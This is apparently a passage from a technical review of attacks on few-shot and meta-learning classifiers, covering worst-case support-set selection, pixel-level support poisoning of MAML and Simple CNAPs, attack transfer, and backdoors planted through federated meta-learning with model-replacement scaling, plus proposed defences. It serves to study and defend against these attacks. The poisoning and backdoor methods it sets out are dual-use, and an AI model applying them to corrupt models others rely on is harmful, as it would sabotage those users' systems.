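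### Natural fragility and attack

The selection of examples was effectively adversarial, even though the photographs were not manipulated and Agarwal and colleagues describe these failures as free of any adversary. The search used the trained model, 2,000 labelled candidates and 1,000 labelled queries for a five-class task to choose examples that would do as much damage as possible. An ordinary user doesn't have these resources. Someone with 3,000 labelled images could train a better classifier and wouldn't need few-shot learning.

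The results show that the support set can ruin the adapted model even when it contains only genuine pictures, but they do not show that this happens by accident at any appreciable rate.

An attacker who could influence which genuine photographs a user picks, for example by arranging the pictures on a website, might be able to run the same search on a copy of the model, using labelled images collected for the purpose. Comparing the files with the originals would not reveal this poisoning by selection, because no pixel or label has been changed. To reach the accuracies in the table, though, the attacker would have to control most of the support set, and pictures chosen against one set of queries would also have to lower accuracy on the user's queries. An attacker who can also alter the images has far more freedom, because they don't need to find harmful pictures that already exist.

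### Training on the worst support sets

If the search can find harmful support sets, a developer could use them in training. Agarwal and colleagues tried this by taking normally trained models and continuing meta-training for 60,000 practice tasks. On each task, they ran the greedy search and used the worst-case images in place of random ones. (Their appendix describes these images as the query data in the update, which doesn't quite match the main text.) This is adversarial training that selects images instead of changing their pixels.

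| Worst one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS | Training classes, before | Training classes, after | New classes, before | New classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2 | 13.8% | 46.3% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 77.8% | 90.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 9.7% | 93.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

For the support vector machine, the fix worked almost completely on tasks made from the training classes but had no effect on new classes. The pattern was the same on FC100. A developer who tested only on training classes would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

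Even without the extra training, the ridge-regression version had a worst case of 78% on the training classes and 5% on new ones. This is probably because the network had learned to pack each of its 64 training classes into a tight cluster, so that any picture represented its class well. Its training did not require it to do the same for classes it had never seen. When Agarwal and colleagues plotted the feature vectors after adversarial training, the training classes formed compact, widely separated clusters, while the test classes remained loose.

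A feature extractor can produce loose clusters and still separate the classes well. On one test task, a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% accuracy. With the same features, the worst choice of one image per class gave 2.9%, because one badly placed point from each class was enough to put the boundaries in the wrong place.

### How far apart the classes must be

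Agarwal and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem. It concerns two classes whose feature vectors form round Gaussian clouds in m dimensions. The clouds have their centres at μ and −μ, and each coordinate varies around the centre with standard deviation σ. The learner sees one example of each class and draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, which is the flat surface halfway between the two points. A one-shot prototypical network would draw the same boundary. The theorem states that if, for some t > 0,

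$$\|\mu\| = \big(m + \sqrt{2mt} + 2t\big)\,\sigma$$

then with probability at least $(1-e^{-t})^2$ the error rate is at most $\Phi(-\|\mu\|/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since m is the largest term, the required separation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues call this degree of separation "necessary to guarantee robustness".

The theorem proves that classes this far apart are safe. It doesn't determine whether closer classes are safe too, and a better argument might show that they are.

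In fact the paper's own proof seems to need much less. It draws a ball of radius rσ around each centre and shows that if ‖μ‖ exceeds 2rσ, the halfway surface between any point in one ball and any point in the other leaves both balls on their correct sides. The error is then tiny. It remains to choose r large enough that a random example almost always falls inside its ball. The squared distance of an example from its centre, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m. The probability of landing in the ball is therefore the chi-square distribution function at r². The proof evaluates it at r. With the square restored, a standard tail bound shows that

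$$r^2 = m + 2\sqrt{mt} + 2t$$

is enough, so r is only slightly larger than √m. The separation then has to grow with the square root of the dimension.

The theorem also has a smaller mistake in the other direction. It sets ‖μ‖ equal to rσ, but the proof requires ‖μ‖ to be greater than 2rσ. As stated, the error bound equals the error of the best possible boundary, which a boundary drawn from two random examples will almost never match. Doubling the separation fixes this.

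The correction makes a large difference in 2,560 dimensions. A typical example lies √2560, or about 51, standard deviations from its own centre. With t = 5, which gives a probability of about 98.7%, the published condition requires the two centres to be more than 100 times that distance apart, which no one could expect of a real feature extractor. The corrected condition requires about four times that distance. It also covers examples chosen by an attacker, because the argument about the balls holds for every pair of points inside them. If r is raised from 53 to about 54, the balls contain all 800 candidates from two classes with 99% probability, and then no selection among them could do serious harm.

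Good average accuracy with randomly chosen examples requires far less separation between the classes. If each centre is only 10σ from the midpoint, the two clouds overlap heavily when measured by the balls, but a direct calculation gives an average one-shot error of between 1 and 2%. When the separation is between these two levels, the model can do well on random draws while a search may still find bad ones, which is consistent with the experiments. Real feature vectors don't form round clouds of equal width, so the numbers illustrate the scaling but can't certify any particular system.

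### Larger pretrained feature extractors

The networks in the greedy search were small by current standards and trained on 60 or 64 classes. In *HARD-META-DATASET++*, Basu, Stanley and colleagues (2023) asked whether large pretrained feature extractors have the same weakness. The greedy search took between 20 and 200 minutes per task in their set-up, so they replaced it with a method that was at least 20 times faster. The new method gives each candidate image a weight, computes every prototype as a weighted average, changes the weights by one gradient step that raises the loss on the queries, and keeps the images with the largest weights. The resulting tasks were about as hard as those from the greedy search.

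One study used a single pretrained network that classified by prototypes to select hard support sets from a wide range of image collections, then tested many other networks on them. Every network's accuracy fell by at least 20 to 25% compared with random tasks, and further meta-training didn't close the gap. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, ranked only sixth on ordinary tasks but reached the highest accuracy on the hard ones when the whole network was fine-tuned.

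These drops are smaller than those in the greedy search on CIFAR-FS, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. Many of the tasks here had more examples per class, and the hard sets were the worst for only one network. The other networks might each do worse on sets selected against them.

Basu and colleagues also traced some of the difficulty to a mismatch between support images and queries, which a person could check for. In one collection, when they used queries that showed objects from the front or back, the search mostly chose support images taken from the side. In ORBIT, a collection of phone videos that blind people recorded, the hard support sets differed more from their queries in blur, framing and similar faults than the easy ones did. A user can avoid some of this mismatch by photographing a new object under the conditions in which the system will later have to recognize it.

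More recent work has mostly examined how much a good choice of examples can help instead. The gain can be considerable in medical imaging, where a specialist has to outline an organ by hand in every example. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Active few-shot segmentation by reinforcing data selection*, trained a program to pick the most useful scans for a Reptile model that outlines structures in pelvic MRI. The program chooses four of 32 unlabelled scans for a specialist to label. The overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 51 with random scans to 59 with the chosen ones. With 16 labelled scans, the advantage was still nearly 7 points. The program did better than methods that score each scan separately, which suggests that an example's value depends on the others in the set. In one case it included a scan with a distortion found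 in about a tenth of the images, and the adapted model then handled a distorted query better.

In *Context Matters*, Gehad, Zerefa and colleagues (2026) used a segmentation model that takes labelled example images as part of its input. They selected the images most similar to each query using DINOv3, a large pretrained feature extractor. With one example, choosing the most similar image instead of a random one raised the median overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.16 on heart ultrasound and 0.14 on blood cells. With 16 examples, most of the advantage was gone, because a random set of that size usually contains an image similar to the query.

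Other systems seem less sensitive. For *Orion-Bix* (2025), a model for data in tables, results differed by only 3 to 5 points between random and carefully selected sets of 32 examples, and the random sets did slightly better. *FSDAM* (2025), which predicts where drivers look, varied little across three random support sets, and its developers call it robust to the choice. Three sets are too few to support that conclusion, because if one support set in a hundred were disastrous, three random draws would include no such set 97% of the time.

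Some bad support sets may be recognisable in advance. Gehad and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the query and support images alone, whether the result would fall below the median quality for its dataset. Given one poor result and one good one, it identified the poor one 69 to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained it on hundreds of random support sets for each of many labelled queries, and a user with a new task and five pictures would not have that much data.

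## Attacks on the examples a learner adapts to

Agarwal and colleagues' search had to pick all 25 support images to ruin a five-shot task with unaltered photographs. An attacker who can change pixels needs to control fewer images. Xu and colleagues lowered MAML's accuracy by 15 points by altering one image out of 25, and reduced it to 16% by altering ten.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

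Write S for the support set of n labelled images, A(S) for the model that the learner produces from it, and $L_D$ for that model's loss on clean data D. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to image i and leaves its label alone. Poisoning the support set then means solving

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L_D\big(A(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

$$\text{subject to } \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } \delta_i \neq 0 \text{ for at most } k \text{ images}$$

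The first condition keeps each change hard to see, since $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The second caps the number of altered images. The altered images enter only through A, and the loss is on clean data, so adapting to them must cause errors on other images, not just on the altered ones.

The attacker doesn't know which queries the user will later submit, so needs a stand-in for them. Xu and colleagues use the original support images, searching for changes that make the adapted model misclassify the clean versions of its own 25 examples. This requires no extra data. Oldewage and colleagues use a separate set of labelled queries, which requires more data but is closer to what the attacker wants the model to get wrong.

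An attacker must choose which images to alter as well as how to change their pixels. There are about 3.3 million ways to pick ten images out of 25, so Xu and colleagues pick them greedily. They use projected gradient descent to change the pixels.

Problems like this, with one optimisation nested inside another, are very hard to solve for ordinary deep networks. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) poisoned conventionally trained image classifiers, for which the inner optimisation is a whole training run, about 100,000 steps in their setting. They call the full problem intractable, and their attack simulates only two training steps ahead. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, MAML's inner optimisation lasts between one and ten steps, so an attacker can run and differentiate through all of it.

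### Why the gradient has to pass through MAML's updates

The altered pictures affect $L_D$ only through the adapted weights. If the attacker treated those weights as fixed, the gradient with respect to the pixels would be zero and the search would make no progress. The attacker therefore has to work out how the weights change with the pixels.

Let δ stand for all the changes together, $\theta_0$ for MAML's starting point and $L_S(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss on the altered support set. Adaptation takes T steps of the form

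$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t, \delta)$$

and the chain rule gives the attacker's gradient as

$$\nabla_\delta L_D(\theta_T) = \Big(\frac{d\theta_T}{d\delta}\Big)^{\top} \nabla_\theta L_D(\theta_T)$$

With a single step, the first factor is

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{d\delta} = -\alpha\, \nabla_\delta \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_0, \delta)$$

The update already contains the derivative of the support-set loss with respect to the weights, and the attacker differentiates it again with respect to the pixels. This gives a matrix of mixed second derivatives, where each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as one pixel changes.

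Further steps add a complication, because the weights at step t already depend on δ:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\delta} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\delta} - \alpha\, \nabla_\delta \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t, \delta)$$

Here I is the identity matrix and $H_t$ holds the second derivatives of the support loss with respect to the weights, which measure the loss's curvature. The last term is the altered images' influence at step t. The term before it is the influence from earlier steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the curvature. After ten steps, the first step's influence has been multiplied by nine of these factors. It grows 38-fold in a direction where each factor is 1.5, and shrinks to 0.2% of its original size where each is 0.5. The attacker's gradient can therefore become badly scaled as adaptation gets longer, even though the formula remains exact.

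### What altered images did to MAML

Xu and colleagues attacked MAML on 100 five-way five-shot tasks, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual limit for photographs. On mini-ImageNet, with one adaptation step, MAML's accuracy was 63.3% when all 25 support images were clean. It fell to 48.2% with one altered image and to 16.2% with ten, which is below the 20% expected from guessing.

Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the harm must come from the direction of the change. As a rough calculation, suppose that the loss responds about equally strongly to each of the 21,168 numbers in a mini-ImageNet picture. The effects add up if the attacker moves every number in the harmful direction, but they mostly cancel if the moves are random, which typically makes the total smaller by a factor of √21,168, or about 145. A user who tested a learner by adding random noise to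 its examples would therefore wrongly conclude that it was robust.

Xu and colleagues kept only tasks with a clean accuracy above 55%, which excludes those the model had barely learned and on which it had little accuracy to lose. The clean accuracies are therefore higher than MAML's average over all tasks, and the losses in percentage points are probably larger too. Xu and colleagues also optimised the attack separately for each task, so the results show how much an attacker can do to one known task, but not whether pictures crafted for one task would harm another.

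The losses were smaller on Omniglot, even though its limit was much looser. MAML classifies clean Omniglot tasks almost perfectly, so an attacker probably has to shift the decision boundaries a long way before any query is misclassified.

Some of the attacks aimed to lower accuracy on a single class. Xu and colleagues found that these attacks could work even when they altered only images of another class. This fits the gradient calculation in the previous section, where one altered telephone picture changed weights that all five classes share. It also makes the fault hard to trace, because a user who notices that the model keeps failing on beds will naturally check the bed photographs, which may all be clean.

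The attack in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) replaces every support example of the target class. It draws the examples of the other classes at random while crafting the new images, so that the result won't depend on which classes are in the task. The altered images still look like the target class to a person, and the model classifies them as belonging together, but it assigns genuine queries of that class to other classes. Checking whether the examples of a class agree with one another would not, by itself, expose this attack.

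### Is speed to blame?

If fast adaptation makes MAML fragile, slower adaptation should help. Xu and colleagues repeated their attacks with five and ten adaptation steps, and their mini-ImageNet results with one altered image seem to support this.

| Adaptation steps | Clean accuracy | One image altered | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.3% | 48.2% | 15.1 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 56.6% | 9.9 |

(The paper's text gives the clean accuracy after ten steps as 65.2%. The figure here is from its table.)

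A gap of five points is unlikely to be due to chance. If accuracy varies by about 10 points from task to task, an average over 100 tasks is uncertain by about one point. But the Omniglot results show no steady trend with the number of steps, so any protection from slower adaptation isn't general.

The mini-ImageNet result has at least two possible explanations. The first is that longer adaptation may actually protect the model. As the previous section showed, an image's pull on the weights is proportional to the model's error on it. If an altered image pushes the model towards misclassifying clean support images, those images pull harder at the next step, which can correct the damage. Ten-step adaptation leaves nine steps for this correction, while one-step adaptation leaves none.

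The other possibility is that the attack got worse. The attacker's gradient has to run back through ten steps instead of one, so a search of fixed length may find poorer changes. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the numerical error in such gradients grows with every step, even for simple problems, which is one reason they look only two steps ahead. They also describe how Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to poison deep networks by differentiating through 60 to 200 training steps, failed, and wrongly concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms. The attack had been weak, and Huang and colleagues later poisoned deep networks with a better search.

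Two experiments could help separate the explanations. The first would run the search against the ten-step model for much longer, or restart it many times, to see whether the gap closes. The second would test the images crafted against the one-step model on the ten-step model. If they did more damage than the images crafted directly for that model, the search would have missed stronger attacks. Until someone runs these experiments, the gap of five points is weak evidence that extra steps make a learner safer. Even if the protection is real, it is modest, since MAML still lost almost 10 points after ten steps when one image in 25 was altered.

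Fast adaptation depends on the learned starting point as well as the number of steps. Xu and colleagues also trained networks from random weights for the same small numbers of steps, and these reached only about 23 to 28% accuracy. With ten altered images, MAML did worse than that, at 16.2%. This doesn't show that the learned starting point is a weakness, because nobody attacked the randomly initialised networks. But the attack can remove the whole benefit of meta-learning for a user who relies on it because 25 pictures are too few for other methods.

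### A stronger test on larger support sets

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner seem to have independently developed the same kind of attack, which they call adversarial support poisoning. In 2022 they described it as the first poisoning attack on trained few-shot classifiers, although Xu and colleagues had posted one in 2020. Oldewage and colleagues mainly attacked Simple CNAPs, a learner that adapts without gradient steps, but they had similar results against MAML, prototypical networks and an earlier version of CNAPs.

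Simple CNAPs classifies a query by the nearest class prototype, as prototypical networks do, but its feature extractor changes with the task. A second network uses the whole support set to produce a scale ζ and a shift β for the feature extractor's intermediate outputs. FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) layers apply them, turning an output x into ζx + β. An altered support image can therefore do harm both by moving the prototype of its own class and by changing the scales and shifts, which affect how the network processes images of every class.

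Oldewage and colleagues took their tasks from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines ten image collections and varies the number of classes and examples. They added three more collections. Because support sets can contain up to 500 images, the researchers altered only a fifth of the examples, spread over all the classes. They let each pixel value change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 levels out of 255, somewhat more than Xu and colleagues allowed for photographs.

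For comparison, they used a method called a swap attack, which needs less computation. It first adapts the model to the clean support set, then alters other labelled images one at a time, as in ordinary evasion, until the model misclassifies them. It then puts these images into the support set. The method doesn't optimise the images for their effect on learning, and it doesn't require a gradient through the adaptation. The table gives the accuracy of Simple CNAPs, in percent, on several of the collections. "New queries" are those the attacker did not use to build the attack.

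| | Clean | Support poisoning, attacker's own queries | Support poisoning, new queries | Swap attack, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 |
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 |
| Birds | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 |
| Flowers | 89.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 |

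The poisoned learner was close to useless on photographs, even on new queries. Crafting the images jointly also worked much better than the swap attack.

Sketches and digits held up considerably better than photographs, as Omniglot had in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

### Attacks built on the wrong model

In these experiments the attacker had access to the model itself. To test attacks without this access, Oldewage and colleagues crafted support sets on one version of Simple CNAPs (the surrogate) and tried them on other versions (the targets). One target used the same feature extractor with its FiLM layers switched off. Another used a second extractor of the same design, trained on the same data under similar conditions but without FiLM layers. Evasion attacks often transfer between models that differ far more than these do.

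The attacker in these tests could change each pixel value by up to 30% of its range, or about 77 levels out of 255, nearly ten times what Xu and colleagues allowed. Oldewage and colleagues describe changes of this size as mostly imperceptible, which seems generous for photographs. The accuracies below, in percent, are for CIFAR-100.

| | Clean | Jointly crafted images | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
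| **All support images altered** | | | |
| Surrogate | 54.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Same extractor, FiLM off | 50.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Second extractor | 39.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| **Half of them altered** | | | |
| Surrogate | 54.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Same extractor, FiLM off | 50.5 | 32.7 | 28.2 |
| Second extractor | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |

Joint crafting gave no advantage on the targets. The swapped images, which were not designed for poisoning, did about as much harm in every row that involved a target, and more on ImageNet. There, with a limit of 10% of the pixel range, jointly crafted images lowered the second extractor's accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, while the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%.

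Support poisoning can transfer between extractors. When the attacker altered the whole support set, accuracy on the second extractor fell from 39.1% to about 10%. The attacks transferred poorly when half of the images stayed clean, lowering accuracy by only 10 or 11 points. In one later test, which altered only a fifth of the images, jointly crafted images lowered the second extractor's accuracy by about 3 points and swapped images by about 7. How much of the support set the attacker controls seems to matter more than how the images are crafted. Someone who publishes a complete, labelled set of examples for download is therefore in a much better position than someone who slips a few pictures into a search engine's results.

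### Two explanations and four remedies

Oldewage and colleagues considered two reasons for the poor transfer. The surrogate's and target's feature extractors may place images too differently, so that their class boundaries lie in different places. Or the attack may overfit by exploiting details peculiar to one surrogate or one support set. None of the four remedies they tried gave joint crafting a significant advantage over the swap attack.

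To reduce the mismatch, they relabelled the surrogate's support images with the target model's predictions, so that the surrogate would draw similar boundaries. This improved transfer. With half of the images altered, the second extractor's accuracy fell to 19.2%, compared with 28.9% before. But the swap attack improved nearly as much, lowering accuracy to 21.4%. Relabelling also requires an attacker who can submit images to the target and see its predictions.

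The second remedy started from the swap attack, on the theory that the joint search was finding solutions that depended too much on one extractor. It used half of the search budget for an ordinary evasion attack and the other half for joint crafting. On ImageNet, the resulting attack transferred slightly worse than joint crafting alone.

In the third test, Oldewage and colleagues swapped different clean images in and out of the support set during the search, because they suspected that a poisoned image's effect depends on the clean images around it. With half of the set altered, the target's accuracy was 30.0%, no lower than without the swapping. They could not give the attack more data than in the other tests, so using a greater variety of clean images meant poisoning fewer images. With only a fifth of the set altered, the attack did little harm.

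The fourth was dropout, a standard cure for overfitting, which randomly switched off parts of the surrogate's FiLM layers during the search. The best version lowered the target's accuracy to 26.5%, slightly below 28.9%, but the difference from the swap attack was still not statistically significant.

All four remedies relied on a single surrogate. Huang and colleagues had found the same problem with conventionally trained networks: images crafted on one surrogate overfitted to its weights and failed on networks that started from other random weights. They solved it by crafting the images on 24 networks at once, each at a different stage of training. Whenever a network finished training, they restarted it from new random weights. These images transferred to networks with unknown architectures and training settings. The images also worked on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains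 a model on a customer's images without revealing how.

That attack was designed only to make the trained network misclassify one chosen photograph, and the method might not carry over to ruining a model's overall accuracy. The obvious next experiment is to meta-train or download several feature extractors, as an attacker could, and look for support images that harm all of them. Oldewage and colleagues concluded that poor transfer prevents their attack from being used in real life. Their results support this for an attacker with one surrogate and part of the support set, but not for one with a varied collection of surrogates.

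### Later evidence on transfer

Few researchers seem to have returned to this question with image learners. The closest later evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which can learn a task from examples in their input. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from 40 examples and apply it to a new input. It then altered three of the examples to force a particular wrong answer, without requiring the changes to be small.

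The attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when the larger models differed only in their random seed. These larger models were about equally accurate on ordinary tasks, so Anwar and colleagues suggest that they had learned different procedures for using the examples. If the same is true of image learners, an attacker might need the target model's actual weights, rather than just a surrogate with the same design.

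Forcing a model to give a chosen answer is harder than causing errors, though, and attacks that try to do so generally transfer less well between models. In another experiment, they computed altered examples from a formula for a much simpler transformer, one that in effect takes a single gradient step, and gave them to standard transformers. The predictions missed the attacker's chosen value by a wide margin but also moved well away from the correct answer, so the attack would succeed if the goal were only to make the model fail.

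Transfer matters only to attackers who lack the model, and many may have it. As few-shot systems have moved to large pretrained feature extractors, more of them share weights that anyone can download. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper on defences, restates Oldewage and colleagues' objective for classifiers built on CLIP, whose weights are public. If a user computes prototypes with a public extractor, an attacker with the same weights can reproduce the adaptation exactly, except for the effect of any support images the user got from other sources. The white-box results then apply, and the remaining obstacle is that the attacker cannot see the clean examples, which is the problem shuffling was meant to overcome.

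## Whether one manipulation spreads to many tasks

A poisoned support set harms one adapted model. The premise about reused experience describes a more lasting danger. If an attacker alters the meta-learner itself, every model that users later adapt from it inherits the flaw, unless adapting to clean examples erases it.

*Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) tested the premise on a Reptile model that several users train together. The longer journal version, *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022), added face recognition and a larger group of users.

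### How one update enters a shared model

Federated meta-learning works as in the hospital example. In each round, some of the users run Reptile on their own tasks. If this moves user i's copy from the shared weights $\theta_G$ to $\theta_i$, the server receives the difference $u_i = \theta_i - \theta_G$ and updates the shared weights:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

If three users take part and count equally, each $\alpha_i$ is 1/3, so averaging shrinks a harmful update to a third of its size. The attacker can compensate by tripling the update before sending it. With $\theta_a$ for the attacker's own weights, the new shared weights are

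$$\theta_G + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3(\theta_a - \theta_G) + \tfrac{1}{3}(u_2 + u_3) = \theta_a + \tfrac{1}{3}(u_2 + u_3)$$

Once the shared model has nearly finished training, the honest updates $u_2$ and $u_3$ are small, so everyone receives a model very close to the attacker's. Security researchers call this model replacement.

The attacker also runs Reptile, but with mislabelled images. On mini-ImageNet, Chen and colleagues used "arctic fox" as the target class and "yawl", a kind of sailing boat, as the backdoor class. They added a visual mark to pictures of yawls and labelled them as foxes. Each of the attacker's practice tasks contained four ordinary classes, which kept up the model's general accuracy, and an "arctic fox" class that mixed real foxes with marked yawls. If the attack works, a user who later teaches the model to recognise foxes gets a classifier that mistakes marked yawls for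 foxes.

The attack takes a lot of training. The attacker ran 150,000 episodes on mini-ImageNet, which took about seven and a half hours, while an honest user ran 100 episodes per round.

### One poisoned update among four users

The main experiments had four users, one of them the attacker, and the server combined three updates per round. The honest users first trained the model until it reached good accuracy. The attacker then sent a single update, multiplied by three. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues adapted the shared model to 5-way 5-shot tasks with clean support sets and counted how often the adapted models assigned marked images to the target class.

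On Omniglot, the adapted models misclassified about 78% of the attacker's marked images and 77% of new ones. After 50 more rounds of training without the attack, they still misclassified 50% of both. On mini-ImageNet, they misclassified 74% of the attacker's images and 55% of new ones, and after 100 rounds without the attack, they still misclassified 68% and 48%.

The attack was better hidden on Omniglot, where accuracy on other classes fell by only about one percentage point. On mini-ImageNet it fell from about 60% to 50%, a drop that a user tracking accuracy would notice.

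Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which each person is a class. The mark was a black cowboy hat. The table gives the percentage of new marked images that the adapted models assigned to the target, right after the attack and after the honest rounds. The columns differ in whether honest users had correctly labelled images of the backdoor class.

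| | Honest rounds | No such images | In meta-training | In meta-training and the support set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 50 | 77 → 50 | 83 → 50 | 75 → 40 |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 55 → 48 | 50 → 42 | 32 → 25 |
| CelebA, 4 users | 100 | 90 → 67 | 84 → 74 | 76 → 60 |
| CelebA, 8 users | 100 | 90 → 70 | 90 → 86 | 79 → 68 |

Doubling the number of users did not weaken the attack on faces. Having honest users train beforehand on correctly labelled images of the backdoor class did not help much either.

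When the support set contains no yawls, the adapted model has no correct answer for a yawl, and the backdoor only changes which wrong answer it gives. This is still serious in face recognition, because an impostor is usually someone who has not enrolled. When the support set includes yawls, the backdoor has to override a correct answer. After the attack, the model classified about a third of the new yawl pictures as foxes, up from roughly 10% before.

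All the mini-ImageNet results come from one pair of classes, and the choice of pair matters. According to the journal version, an attack on CelebA is less likely to succeed if the impostor and the target look very different, for example because they are of different genders.

The number of rounds is a poor measure of how long a backdoor lasts, because rounds differed in length. Each user ran 1,000 episodes per round on Omniglot but only 100 on mini-ImageNet, so the 50 Omniglot rounds involved five times as much honest training as the 100 mini-ImageNet rounds. This alone may explain why the backdoor faded more slowly on mini-ImageNet. Each honest mini-ImageNet user ran 10,000 episodes after the attack, a fifteenth of what the attacker had run. The backdoor survives some honest training, but the experiments don't show that it is permanent.

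### Longer adaptation

Chen and colleagues tested whether more fine-tuning would remove the flaw. They increased the number of steps from 50 to 500, using only clean, correctly labelled images. This had almost no effect when the support set contained no images of the backdoor class. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% on Omniglot. On mini-ImageNet, it stayed at about 75% on the attacker's images and 50% on new ones.

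Correctly labelled images of the backdoor class helped more. They lowered the attack's success by about 20 points on mini-ImageNet, but only by about 10 on Omniglot. In the face experiments, Chen and colleagues found a reduction of 3 to 10 points. Using 15 support images per person instead of five also helped only slightly, and the adapted models still accepted 85% of new marked faces.

A likely explanation is that a good starting point makes the errors on the support images small after a few steps, so the images soon stop changing the weights. No clean support image contains the mark, so adaptation never directly corrects the model's response to it. Fast adaptation may therefore help preserve the backdoor, because a model that needs only small changes to learn a new task leaves most of the shared weights as they were.

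### Which tasks the flaw can reach

The attack can succeed only if the target class occurs in the victim's task. If a user teaches the model to tell snails from telephones, it cannot label anything "arctic fox". If users picked their five classes at random from 100, one task in 20 would include a given target. An attacker can improve these odds by choosing several targets or by knowing the victim. Chen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who collects online photographs of a user's friend so that the model will later mistake impostors for that friend.

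The test tasks were also close to the training tasks, because they combined the target class with other classes from meta-training, and the honest users had trained on the target class too. The experiments therefore show that one manipulation can affect several users and many related tasks, but they don't establish the common premise that it affects every new task.

The results could look more general than they are because the attacker's practice tasks always assigned the target class to the last of the network's five outputs. The backdoor might therefore partly link the mark to that output rather than to the features of a fox. Shuffling the order of the classes in the victims' tasks would test this.

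### Larger groups of users

Four users are very few. In ordinary federated learning, where all users share one task, honest updates gradually remove a backdoor. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks with 100 users, ten per round, and measured their success 120 rounds after the poisoning. On traffic signs, the paper's new attack had by then a success rate 57 percentage points higher than an established attack's, so the older attack's rate was at most 43%. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still describes long-term durability as underexplored.

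*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of a larger group with meta-learning. It also used 100 users with ten per round, and 10% of the users were malicious. Several of its systems let each user adapt the shared model to private data. One of these is a federated version of MAML that drops the second derivatives. For this version, the table gives the percentage of marked inputs that honest users' adapted models assigned to the attacker's class. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and N-BaIoT contains network traffic from household devices.

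| | No attack | Amplified updates | Poisoned updates, not amplified | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.2 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 89.5 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 | 27.4 | 93.0 | 100 |
| N-BaIoT | 12.1 | 29.6 | 75.7 | 93.7 |

Amplification, which worked so well among four users, did worst here. On the clothing data, the adapted models behaved almost as if no attack had happened. PFedBA, Lyu and colleagues' attack, succeeded almost every time. It adjusts the mark so that learning the backdoor changes the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the honest task, so adapting to honest data does little to undo the backdoor. With a second version of federated MAML, PFedBA succeeded between 83% and 99.8% of the time.

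Local adaptation therefore offers some protection against crude attacks but little against attacks designed to survive it. All users in these experiments shared the same classes in different proportions, so the results apply to spread across users but not to new classes.

### Partly erasing what the users share

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence that each user can apply alone. It makes two changes. The user first blends the shared weights θ with fresh random weights $\theta_r$:

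$$\theta' = 0.3\,\theta + 0.7\,\theta_r$$

The adapted model then classifies an image by its similarity to the user's support images, as matching networks do, so it no longer needs the shared model's final layer. The user fine-tunes the blended network and a few extra weights that control how much each feature counts.

With this defence, the attack's success fell to about 20% on Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, which is chance level. When the support set included the backdoor class, success fell to about 0% on Omniglot and 10% on mini-ImageNet. Accuracy stayed above 96% on Omniglot, but on mini-ImageNet it dropped from about 60% before the attack to about 35%, or from 40 points above chance to 15.

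Chen and colleagues varied the changes separately, so comparing those runs can show which change is responsible for the effect. The table gives attack success when the support set contained no images of the backdoor class.

| Share of the original weights | Classification | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary fine-tuning | Above 80% | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| 60% | Similarity | Not removed | Removed | About 90% |
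| 30% | Similarity | About 20% | About 20% | About 50% |
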